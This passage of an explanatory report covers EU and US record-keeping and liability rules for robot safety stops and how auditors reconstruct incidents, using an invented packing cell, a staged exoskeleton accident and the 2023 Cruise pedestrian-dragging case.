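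These are also requirements for how a manufacturer designs and builds a machine, so they don't clearly oblige the operator to keep the storage drive when replacing the robot's computer. A purchase contract should therefore name the party that keeps the data after a repair, a sale or the end of a service agreement.

### Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 of the AI Act

Under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists three purposes the logs must serve: helping to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting monitoring after sale, and letting people monitor the system in operation. Article 12 covers what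 the system must be able to record, while Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the resulting logs.

| Article of the AI Act | Who has the duty | What the duty is | On the list for transfer to machinery law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, the company that supplies the system | Build in automatic logging | Yes |
| 19 | Provider | Keep logs under its control for at least six months | Yes |
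| 26 | Deployer, the company that uses the system | Keep logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents | No |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Yes |

Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires suppliers to keep logs for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different one. aai-institute's *Record keeping* describes the matching duty for deployers in Article 26. Both duties cover only the logs each party controls, so a supplier may have nothing to keep if its customer stores all the logs locally.

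Under Article 73, a provider generally has to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious harm to a person's health counts as a serious incident. While investigating, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A supplier that rolls its policy back after an injury could easily make such a change, so it should first save a copy of the version that was running.

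### When a robot's AI is high-risk

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explain the test for AI inside a product. The AI system must be a safety component, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment.

The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of areas such as automation, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

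The packing policy is hard to classify under this definition. Its purpose is to automate packing, but it also moves an arm that can injure someone, so whether its failure "would endanger" people depends on whether the assessment includes the light curtain.

Whether a system is high-risk probably depends on the condition about third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for safety components with self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour and for machines with such systems built in, where these systems ensure safety functions. The packing policy ensures no safety function, so it is probably not high-risk. A learned camera model built to stop the arm when it detects a person would probably be high-risk, provided that its behaviour counts as self-evolving.

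### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It set 2 December 2027 as the start date for the main rules on high-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

More importantly for robots, the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. According to the text on EUR-Lex, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in Section B products, and Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 are not among them. A manufacturer therefore can't apply the AI Act's six-month rule directly to a robot, as the *reg* project did for its storage estimate.

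The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the legislators. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, as well as Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, and must apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months before then, the Machinery Regulation's own logging rules apply without these additions.

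EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but notes that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. Those acts will probably not cover the deployer's duties, because Article 26 isn't on the Commission's list and Annex III governs the design of machines, not the conduct of the companies that use them. The robot's user often has the only complete set of logs, so this omission could matter more than whether records must be kept for six months or a year.

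### What a court can order after an injury

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers, and in some cases importers and others in the supply chain, pay for harm from defective products, including software. Its disclosure procedure works as follows:

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
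2. At that person's request, the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has at its disposal.
3. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.
4. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The defendant can rebut the presumption. The claimant still has to prove the injury and its connection to the defect, although a separate presumption can help if the injury is typical of that defect.

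Suppose the worker in the packing cell sues the cell's builder over a hand injury, and the builder had downloaded the 420 ms record during a service visit. If the builder refuses to hand over the record, the court presumes a defect. The builder may then try to show that the cell was sound when delivered and that the packing company neglected the brakes.

The procedure helps the worker less if only the packing company has the record. An employer that only uses a robot is not normally a defendant under the directive, so the worker would have to rely on national rules about evidence held by third parties. The court also can't order anyone to disclose a record that was never made.

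Under the directive, some missing records can also lead a court to presume that a product is defective. The court must do so if the claimant shows that the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The recitals say this includes products that lack the means to log their operation where the law requires it. This presumption gives a manufacturer a stronger reason to take the Annex III logs seriously than the small chance that an inspector will request them.

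The time limits for claims don't match the retention periods. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. A manufacturer could lawfully delete the one-year safety data two years before the deadline to sue.

The packing company may also need data that only the robot's manufacturer can access. The EU's Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, lets the user of a connected product request data from its use that the data holder can readily obtain, and have it sent to someone else, such as an auditor.

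### What the United States requires

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. Its general recordkeeping rules (29 CFR Part 1904) apply to robot injuries just as they do to forklift injuries. An employer must report a work-related death within 8 hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or in-patient hospitalization within 24 hours.

Most employers with more than ten staff must also enter recordable injuries in an OSHA log within seven days and keep that log for five years after the end of the year it covers. In general, an injury is recordable if it needs more than first aid or keeps the person from normal work. Employees can request copies of the log, which the employer must provide by the end of the next business day.

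The OSHA log lists injuries, not machine events. An entry for a crushed finger may omit when the safety controller switched its outputs. If a light curtain stops a robot arm before it hurts anyone, the log has no entry. Neither part 1904 nor OSHA's general rules on machine guarding and on locking out power require a log of each stop.

If a stop log exists, OSHA can demand it, because its inspectors have the power to require evidence. Inspectors have to work quickly because OSHA can't issue a citation more than six months after a violation.

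In a federal lawsuit, the parties must preserve relevant electronic data once they can reasonably anticipate the case. Under rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may let the jury presume that lost data was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive its opponent of it. A company whose recorder simply overwrote the 420 ms stop would usually avoid that presumption, though the judge could order milder measures to repair the harm to the other side.

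### When the record identifies a worker

A stop record can contain personal data even if it names no one. If the packing cell's reset panel was in use at 14:05 and the shift plan shows one operator on duty, the reset entry identifies that operator. Camera images and badge numbers identify people more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then applies, so the company needs a lawful reason to hold the data and must delete or anonymise it once that reason ends. A note about a worker's injury is health data, which has stricter conditions.

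A legal duty to keep a record justifies keeping only what the duty requires. The Machinery Regulation doesn't require the name of the person who reset a light curtain. To record it, the company would need a separate justification, probably its legitimate interest in investigating accidents, and would have to weigh that interest against the worker's privacy. The chance that video might be useful one day is a weak justification for keeping it for five years.

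The AI Act doesn't settle the conflict either, because the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex keeps data protection law in force for personal data handled under the Act. There are narrow exceptions, but they don't concern stop logs.

Workers also have a practical reason to care how the records are used, because operators may start resetting the cell before inspecting it if managers use reset records to rank them by speed. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour. That consultation is a good time to agree that stop records are for safety only.

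The GDPR also gives the worker who reached through the curtain a right of access to their personal data, including images. The packing company should normally answer a request within a month. The right doesn't cover the whole machine log, but a request may be the quickest way for an injured person to learn that a record exists.

Deleting names from old records would break the hash chain, so the company should keep each name in a separate file and put only a digest of it in the chain. Anyone with a staff list of 40 names could calculate a plain digest of each and find the match, so the recorder should add a long random number to the name before calculating the digest and store that number with the name. After the company deletes the name and the number, auditors can still verify the chain, but nobody can recover the name from the digest.

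### Periods and rights for each kind of record

These EU and US rules contain no general requirement for robot cells to record every stop, whereas cars with automated lane keeping must have an event recorder.

| Kind of record | Duty | Minimum period | Who may demand it | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety software uploaded after delivery | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | 5 years from upload | Competent national authority, with reasons | The version at delivery, versions of the learned policy |
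| Safety decisions of "self-evolving" machines | Same section | 1 year from collection | Competent national authority, with reasons | Fields, time resolution, measured standstill |
| Changes to software or configuration | Annex III, 1.1.9 | None stated | No one named | How long to keep the evidence |
| Technical file with validation results | Machinery Regulation, Article 10 | 10 years from market or service | Market surveillance authority | Stop times measured later in use |
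| Logs of high-risk AI in machines | Delegated acts due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Not yet set; the AI Act's model is 6 months | Not yet set | Duties of the company using the robot |
| E-stop presses, resets and restarts | No specific duty | None | A court, or the worker for their own data | Whether to record them at all |
| Motion rollbacks | No specific duty | None | A court, or the worker for their own data | Whether to record them at all |
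| US injury records | 29 CFR part 1904 | 5 years after the year covered | OSHA, employees and their representatives | All data from the machine |

To apply the table to the packing cell, suppose the cell entered service in Germany on 1 February 2027 and the incident happened on 15 March 2027. Both the Machinery Regulation and the new liability rules then apply.

The builder must keep the validation report until at least 1 February 2037. If the one-year rule covers the cell, the safety controller's input and output entries must be kept until 15 March 2028. No rule clearly requires keeping the records of the measured standstill or the colleague's e-stop press, and none requires keeping the record of the partial rollback. If the builder uploads a new safety program on 1 April 2027 to reduce the arm's speed, the log of that upload must be kept until 1 April 2032.

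A worker who learned of an injury and its cause on the day of the incident would generally have until 15 March 2030 to sue the builder. The packing company should copy the complete record that same day, including the stop, the press, the reset and the rollback, and suspend automatic deletion of the copy. It should name a person to review the copy each year and delete the names and images once they are no longer needed for any claim or investigation. Records of ordinary stops can be deleted much sooner, provided the company first adds each press to the button's running count.

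## Reconstructing an incident from the records

By the time an auditor arrives, people have often settled on an explanation, such as worn brakes, and found a log line that seems to support it. The order of work matters because a hasty step can destroy evidence. Once a technician has replaced the packing cell's brakes, nobody can measure how well the old ones worked. A sound procedure has seven steps:

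1. Secure the originals. Copy the storage of every controller and work only on the copies. Leave the robot, its gripper and its load as they are, and save video before the camera system overwrites it.
2. Check integrity and completeness. Verify signatures and digests, and look for gaps in the sequence numbers and stop counters.
3. Align the clocks and give every time an error range.
4. Build one timeline from all the sources, marking each entry as measured, calculated or reported by a witness.
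5. Compare each record with an independent source.
6. Test rival explanations by working out how the records would differ if each were true.
7. State what the evidence leaves open and which inspection could settle it.

Auditors can easily go wrong at step 5. Two sources are independent only if no single fault could make both wrong in the same way. A supervisor's dashboard that copies its figures from the motion controller can't corroborate the motion controller's log, but a video of the arm can.

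### Three possible findings for a claim

An auditor should break the incident into separate claims and give each one a finding. A claim is supported if reliable evidence fits it and would probably look different if the claim were false. It is contradicted if reliable evidence conflicts with it. If the evidence is missing, damaged or equally compatible with the opposite claim, the finding is "cannot be evaluated".

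The *reg* prototype's query tool can return "could not evaluate", a finding auditors may be tempted to avoid because it looks like a failure to do the job. The tool returns it when a log doesn't record where the robot's motion limits came from, instead of assuming a trustworthy origin. It reports a broken hash chain before anything else, and it attaches an assumption to any answer that depends on the positions of people or objects, since a real robot would have to estimate those.

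The more reliably a recorder catches an event, the more strongly a missing record suggests that the event didn't happen. Suppose a witness remembers somebody pressing a second e-stop button, but the log doesn't show it. If tests show that the recorder catches 95% of presses, a missing entry is 20 times as likely without a press as with one. An auditor who had considered both equally likely should now put the chance of a press at about 5%. If the recorder catches only half of all presses, the chance is still 33%. If nobody knows how many it catches, or whether it was running at the time, the auditor can't use the missing entry to judge whether somebody pressed the button.

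### The packing cell's timeline

In the invented packing cell, the hash chain is intact, the latest digest matches an insurer's copy, and the sequence numbers have no gaps. The two controllers' clocks agreed to within 5 ms at a check shortly before the stop, so the auditor can put the events from both on one timeline.

| Time after the beam broke | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s before | Camera takes the image that the policy later uses to check the return path | Policy's input log |
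| 0 | Worker reaches through the light curtain | Calculated from the data sheet |
| 15 ms | Safety controller's input changes | Safety controller |
| 25 ms | Safety controller switches its outputs off | Safety controller |
| 60 ms | Arm starts to slow down | Joint data |
| 420 ms | Arm reaches standstill | Joint data |
| 900 ms | Colleague presses the e-stop | Safety controller and the colleague |
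| 180 s | Shift leader resets the cell at the fixed panel | Safety controller and badge reader |
| 184 s | Shift leader presses start | Safety controller and badge reader |
| 186 s | Arm starts its rollback | Joint data |
| About 190 s | Gripper touches the tote | Motion controller |

The combined timeline also shows the age of the image, which is missing from the policy's rollback record. The entry "clear" was based on an image that was 190 seconds old when the arm moved.

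### Why the arm stopped late

The stop took 70 ms longer than the validated 350 ms. Worn brakes, a heavier load, a higher speed, a changed setting or a mismatch between the clocks could explain this.

The joint data can rule out a clock mismatch as the cause of the longer stopping time. At validation, the arm started to slow down 60 ms after the beam broke and took another 290 ms to stop. In the incident, it also started to slow down after 60 ms but took another 360 ms to stop. The motion controller timed the whole braking phase with its own clock, so a disagreement with the safety controller's clock can't account for the extra 70 ms.

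The data also has the same speed and posture as at validation, and the checksums of both controllers' settings match the validation report. That leaves the load and the braking force. For one joint that brakes with constant torque, the braking time is

$$t = \frac{J\,\omega}{\tau}$$

where $J$ is the moment of inertia (how strongly the arm and its load resist a change in rotation), $\omega$ the speed of rotation and $\tau$ the braking torque. The braking time rose by a factor of 360/290, or 1.24. A 24% larger moment of inertia would do this, and so would a 19% smaller torque. Both give the same curve, so no amount of further work on the joint data will separate them. The recorded load doesn't help either, because somebody typed it in.

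An inspection can help show whether weak braking or an overweight part caused the long stop. The auditor should first weigh the part that was in the gripper, then have a technician repeat the stop ten times with the validated load. If the arm again takes about 420 ms, the braking is weak. If it takes 350 ms, the part was probably too heavy. Weak braking could come from the mechanical brakes or the drives, depending on when the motors lost power. The drives in this cell don't report that time, so the technician would have to test both.

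### Findings for the packing cell

| Claim | Finding | Evidence | What could add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety controller responded to the light curtain | Supported | Input at 15 ms, outputs off at 25 ms | A test with an outside timer |
| The arm stopped within 350 ms | Contradicted | 420 ms, or 396 to 425 ms allowing for errors | A test with an outside timer |
| Worn brakes caused the delay | Cannot be evaluated | A heavier load fits equally well | Weighing the part and testing the brakes |
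| The e-stop halted the arm | Contradicted | The arm had been still for 480 ms | Video |
| The e-stop button worked | Supported for its signal and latch only | The press registered and held until the reset | A test press while the arm is moving |
| An authorised person reset the cell | Supported | Fixed panel, shift leader's badge | Video, in case somebody borrowed the badge |
| Somebody inspected the cell before the reset | Cannot be evaluated | Three minutes passed, with no entry | Video or witnesses |
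| The policy checked the path after the stop | Contradicted | It used an image from before the stop | The camera system's own log |
| The arm returned to its starting position | Contradicted | The joint data puts it 180 mm short | None needed |
| The worker's hand came close to the arm | Cannot be evaluated | The light curtain registers only a broken beam | Video |

The shift leader had authority to reset and restart the cell. But pressing start doesn't prove that the shift leader knew the arm would go backwards first, and the policy had only a standing permission to retry. An audit report that calls the whole sequence "authorised" would hide both facts.

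The company should also act before the brake test. The stop took longer than the 375 ms that the light curtain's position allows, so the arm should run more slowly or not at all until the company finds the cause.

### A staged accident with a real robot

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse accident that volunteers acted out at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. They used a real exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps the wearer lift things. Because the accident was staged, part of the truth was known in advance and could be compared with the investigators' conclusions, which is rarely possible after a real accident. Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only the type of robot. They inspected the scene, interviewed six people and then read the exoskeleton's Ethical Black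 Box, which stored 12 values once a second.

In the story, a worker called Paul is wearing the exoskeleton when he gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone against his manager's advice. A box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious.

The investigators established the cause of Paul's accident with high confidence. All the values in the log had dropped to zero, so they correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The team had disconnected it on purpose while Paul was not moving a box. The investigators learned from interviews that there had been two accidents. They also learned what the recorder could not store, including the argument, the manager's advice and the fact that Paul hadn't waited for a replacement supervisor.

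The scuffle was harder to reconstruct. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggests that Paul didn't push Mike. But a fault that day had kept the readings of Paul's muscle activity out of the log, and the investigators had low confidence in their conclusion. The readings were also a second apart, so the log could have missed a shove. "Cannot be evaluated" therefore seems the right finding for the claim that Paul pushed Mike.

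Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but they recommend adding a regular heartbeat entry, meaning "robot powered up and working", because a faulty recorder could also produce a record full of zeros. The recommendation is the better guide, since the zeros were convincing partly because they matched Paul's account that the exoskeleton had stopped responding to him.

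Afterwards, the investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews, so that they could ask more pointed questions. They also saw a risk in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. With two investigators, one could take the witnesses' first accounts while the other reads the log, and both could then hold a second round of interviews. The team had trouble interpreting the data without an exoskeleton expert, and wanted a tool to plot or replay it.

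This was one case investigated in one day, so it is weak evidence of how often such investigations succeed. But it suggests that a recorder and witnesses are most useful for different parts of the same event.

### How the Cruise car stopped and then moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

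Cruise (2024) filed two investigations of the collision with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what the car did. Exponent reconstructed this sequence from the car's data and video:

| Time from the car's contact with the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
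| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 s before | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 s after | It comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 s after | It moves off again, later reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 s after | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s after | It comes to its final stop |

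To avoid her completely, the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed in the lane. Exponent therefore concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also concluded that an attentive driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

The car moved a second time because its collision detection system misclassified the impact. The system inferred where the impact had occurred from the object's tracked position just before the collision. At that moment, the laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car and classified a frontal collision as a side impact. The software responded to that kind of side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane instead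 of making an emergency stop.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept searching for a place to stop. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which matches what Or calls a silent failure. One of the car's side cameras showed the pedestrian's lower legs until the car stopped, but the software never tracked them after the contact.

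### Why movement after a stop needs its own record

The car's first stop lasted about 0.05 seconds. A recorder that takes one reading per second would have had a 5% chance of recording it. A recorder that closes its file at the first standstill would have recorded the stop but missed the dragging. With either recorder, an investigator could read "stopped after impact" and never learn that the car moved again.

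The car braked because something was in front of it, then moved again because the software had chosen to pull over. Someone investigating that choice needs the impact classification, the evidence behind it and the map data, none of which belongs in a record of braking.

A robot's recorder should therefore keep running after the robot stops and start a new record for any further movement, even a planned safety measure. Cruise's engineers meant the pull-over to take the car out of traffic, but like the packing cell's rollback, it relied on poor information about what was in the way.

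### What Cruise showed the regulators

Cruise had a complete 45-second video by 2:14 the next morning, which combined nine cameras and showed the dragging, but nobody received a notification until 6:28. By 3:45, an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had probably moved with the pedestrian underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6:00 meeting attended by more than 100 people.

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff planned to show regulators the video without commentary and to explain the dragging only if someone asked.

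| Body | On 3 October | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | The video kept freezing or blanking out, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon | Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports left the dragging out. The 30-day report included it, after GM pressed for this |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video, with glitches. According to the DMV, the footage ended at the first stop | Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October |
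| CPUC | A Cruise employee phoned without mentioning the dragging. He recalled offering the video, which the CPUC's analyst denied in a sworn statement | On 19 October, Cruise described the pull-over in writing but not the dragging, and enclosed the full video |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | The full video played properly. The officials noticed the second movement, asked about it and got answers | |

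Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, even after senior members of the team knew it had moved again. Fortune (2024) reported that early communications with some regulators had also described only the stop.

It is still unclear which video the DMV saw. A forensic check of the presenter's computer found the full video and other versions, and confirmed that he had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but could not establish what he had played. Quinn Emanuel judged that he had probably played the full video, though the officials may not have been able to see the end. The firm had interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators, so a stricter auditor might have chosen "cannot be evaluated".

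The firm also concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Smart Cities Dive reported at the time that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened their own investigations.

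The car had recorded the dragging, a contractor had photographed the trail of blood, and both sets of files were in Cruise's systems before dawn. Whatever anyone intended, the one-day report to regulators still omitted the dragging because the paralegal who drafted the report didn't know about it, and the lawyers who did know didn't add it.

A company can make this less likely by recording its disclosures as well as its incidents. The entry for a meeting should identify the exact file by its digest and record who attended and whether the video played to the end. Staff should also hand over a written list of every movement the machine made, including those after the first stop. Cruise's incident database had a similar gap, since it logged who opened the database but not which photographs they looked at.

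### Reading stop counts across a fleet

Most stops never get an investigation, but a company with many robots can learn from their numbers. Suppose that a company runs an invented fleet of cells like the packing cell and sorts its stops by cause:

| Cause | First quarter, 16,000 hours | Per 1,000 hours | Second quarter, 12,000 hours | Per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reached through the light curtain | 96 | 6 | 36 | 3 |
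| Light curtain triggered with nobody there | 80 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| E-stop pressed because of a danger | 16 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| E-stop pressed to clear a jam | 96 | 6 | 96 | 8 |
| Cause not established | 32 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| All stops | 320 | 20 | 180 | 15 |

The raw count fell by 44%, but the robots also ran for fewer hours. The rate fell by only 25%. To check whether chance could explain that, an analyst can divide the difference between the rates by its standard error:

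$$\frac{20 - 15}{\sqrt{\dfrac{320}{16^2} + \dfrac{180}{12^2}}} \approx 3.2$$

A result above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The formula assumes that stops occur independently, but they often don't. For example, one dirty light curtain could cause 50 stops in a day.

The choice of hours matters too. Suppose people worked near the robots for 8,000 hours in the first quarter and only 3,000 in the second, because the company had added unstaffed night shifts. People then reached through the curtain 12 times per 1,000 staffed hours in both quarters, so they had not become more careful.

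Stops with nobody there are nuisance stops, caused by things like dust or loose packaging. They can be dangerous because people who have repeatedly reset a light curtain for no reason may no longer look before resetting it. A fall from 80 nuisance stops to 12 would be good for the company, unless it came from making the safety controller ignore very short interruptions of the beam. The controller might then also miss a hand moving quickly through it, and every real stop would start later.

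The number of recorded stops equals the number of demands multiplied by the share the system catches. The 36 stops in the second quarter could mean that 36 people reached in and the curtain caught them all, or that 72 reached in and it missed half. A stop log doesn't record missed demands, so it can't distinguish these cases. A second sensor at the opening could distinguish them, provided it didn't share the curtain's wiring or settings. Regular tests in which somebody puts a rod through the beams and checks that the arm stops could also distinguish them. Test stops need their own label because otherwise a quarter with more testing will look more dangerous.

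The e-stop rows would be easy to overlook because the total improved. Operators pressed the button to clear jams a third more often per hour, so they were increasingly using it as a normal stop. An analyst can find these presses by looking for a jam signal just before the press and a quick reset after it, then asking the operators. Stops without an established cause should keep their own row, because moving them to "nuisance" would make the fleet look safer without evidence.

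Rates based on very rare events call for even more caution. Cruise said the October 2023 collision was its cars' first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. The next day, its leaders decided against grounding the fleet, partly because of its overall safety record. But for one event in five million miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million.

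Such a count also depends on who reports the events. According to the report Cruise filed, NHTSA listed four incidents involving pedestrians when it opened its investigation two weeks later. Cruise had reported two of them to the agency, and the other two were known only from social media.
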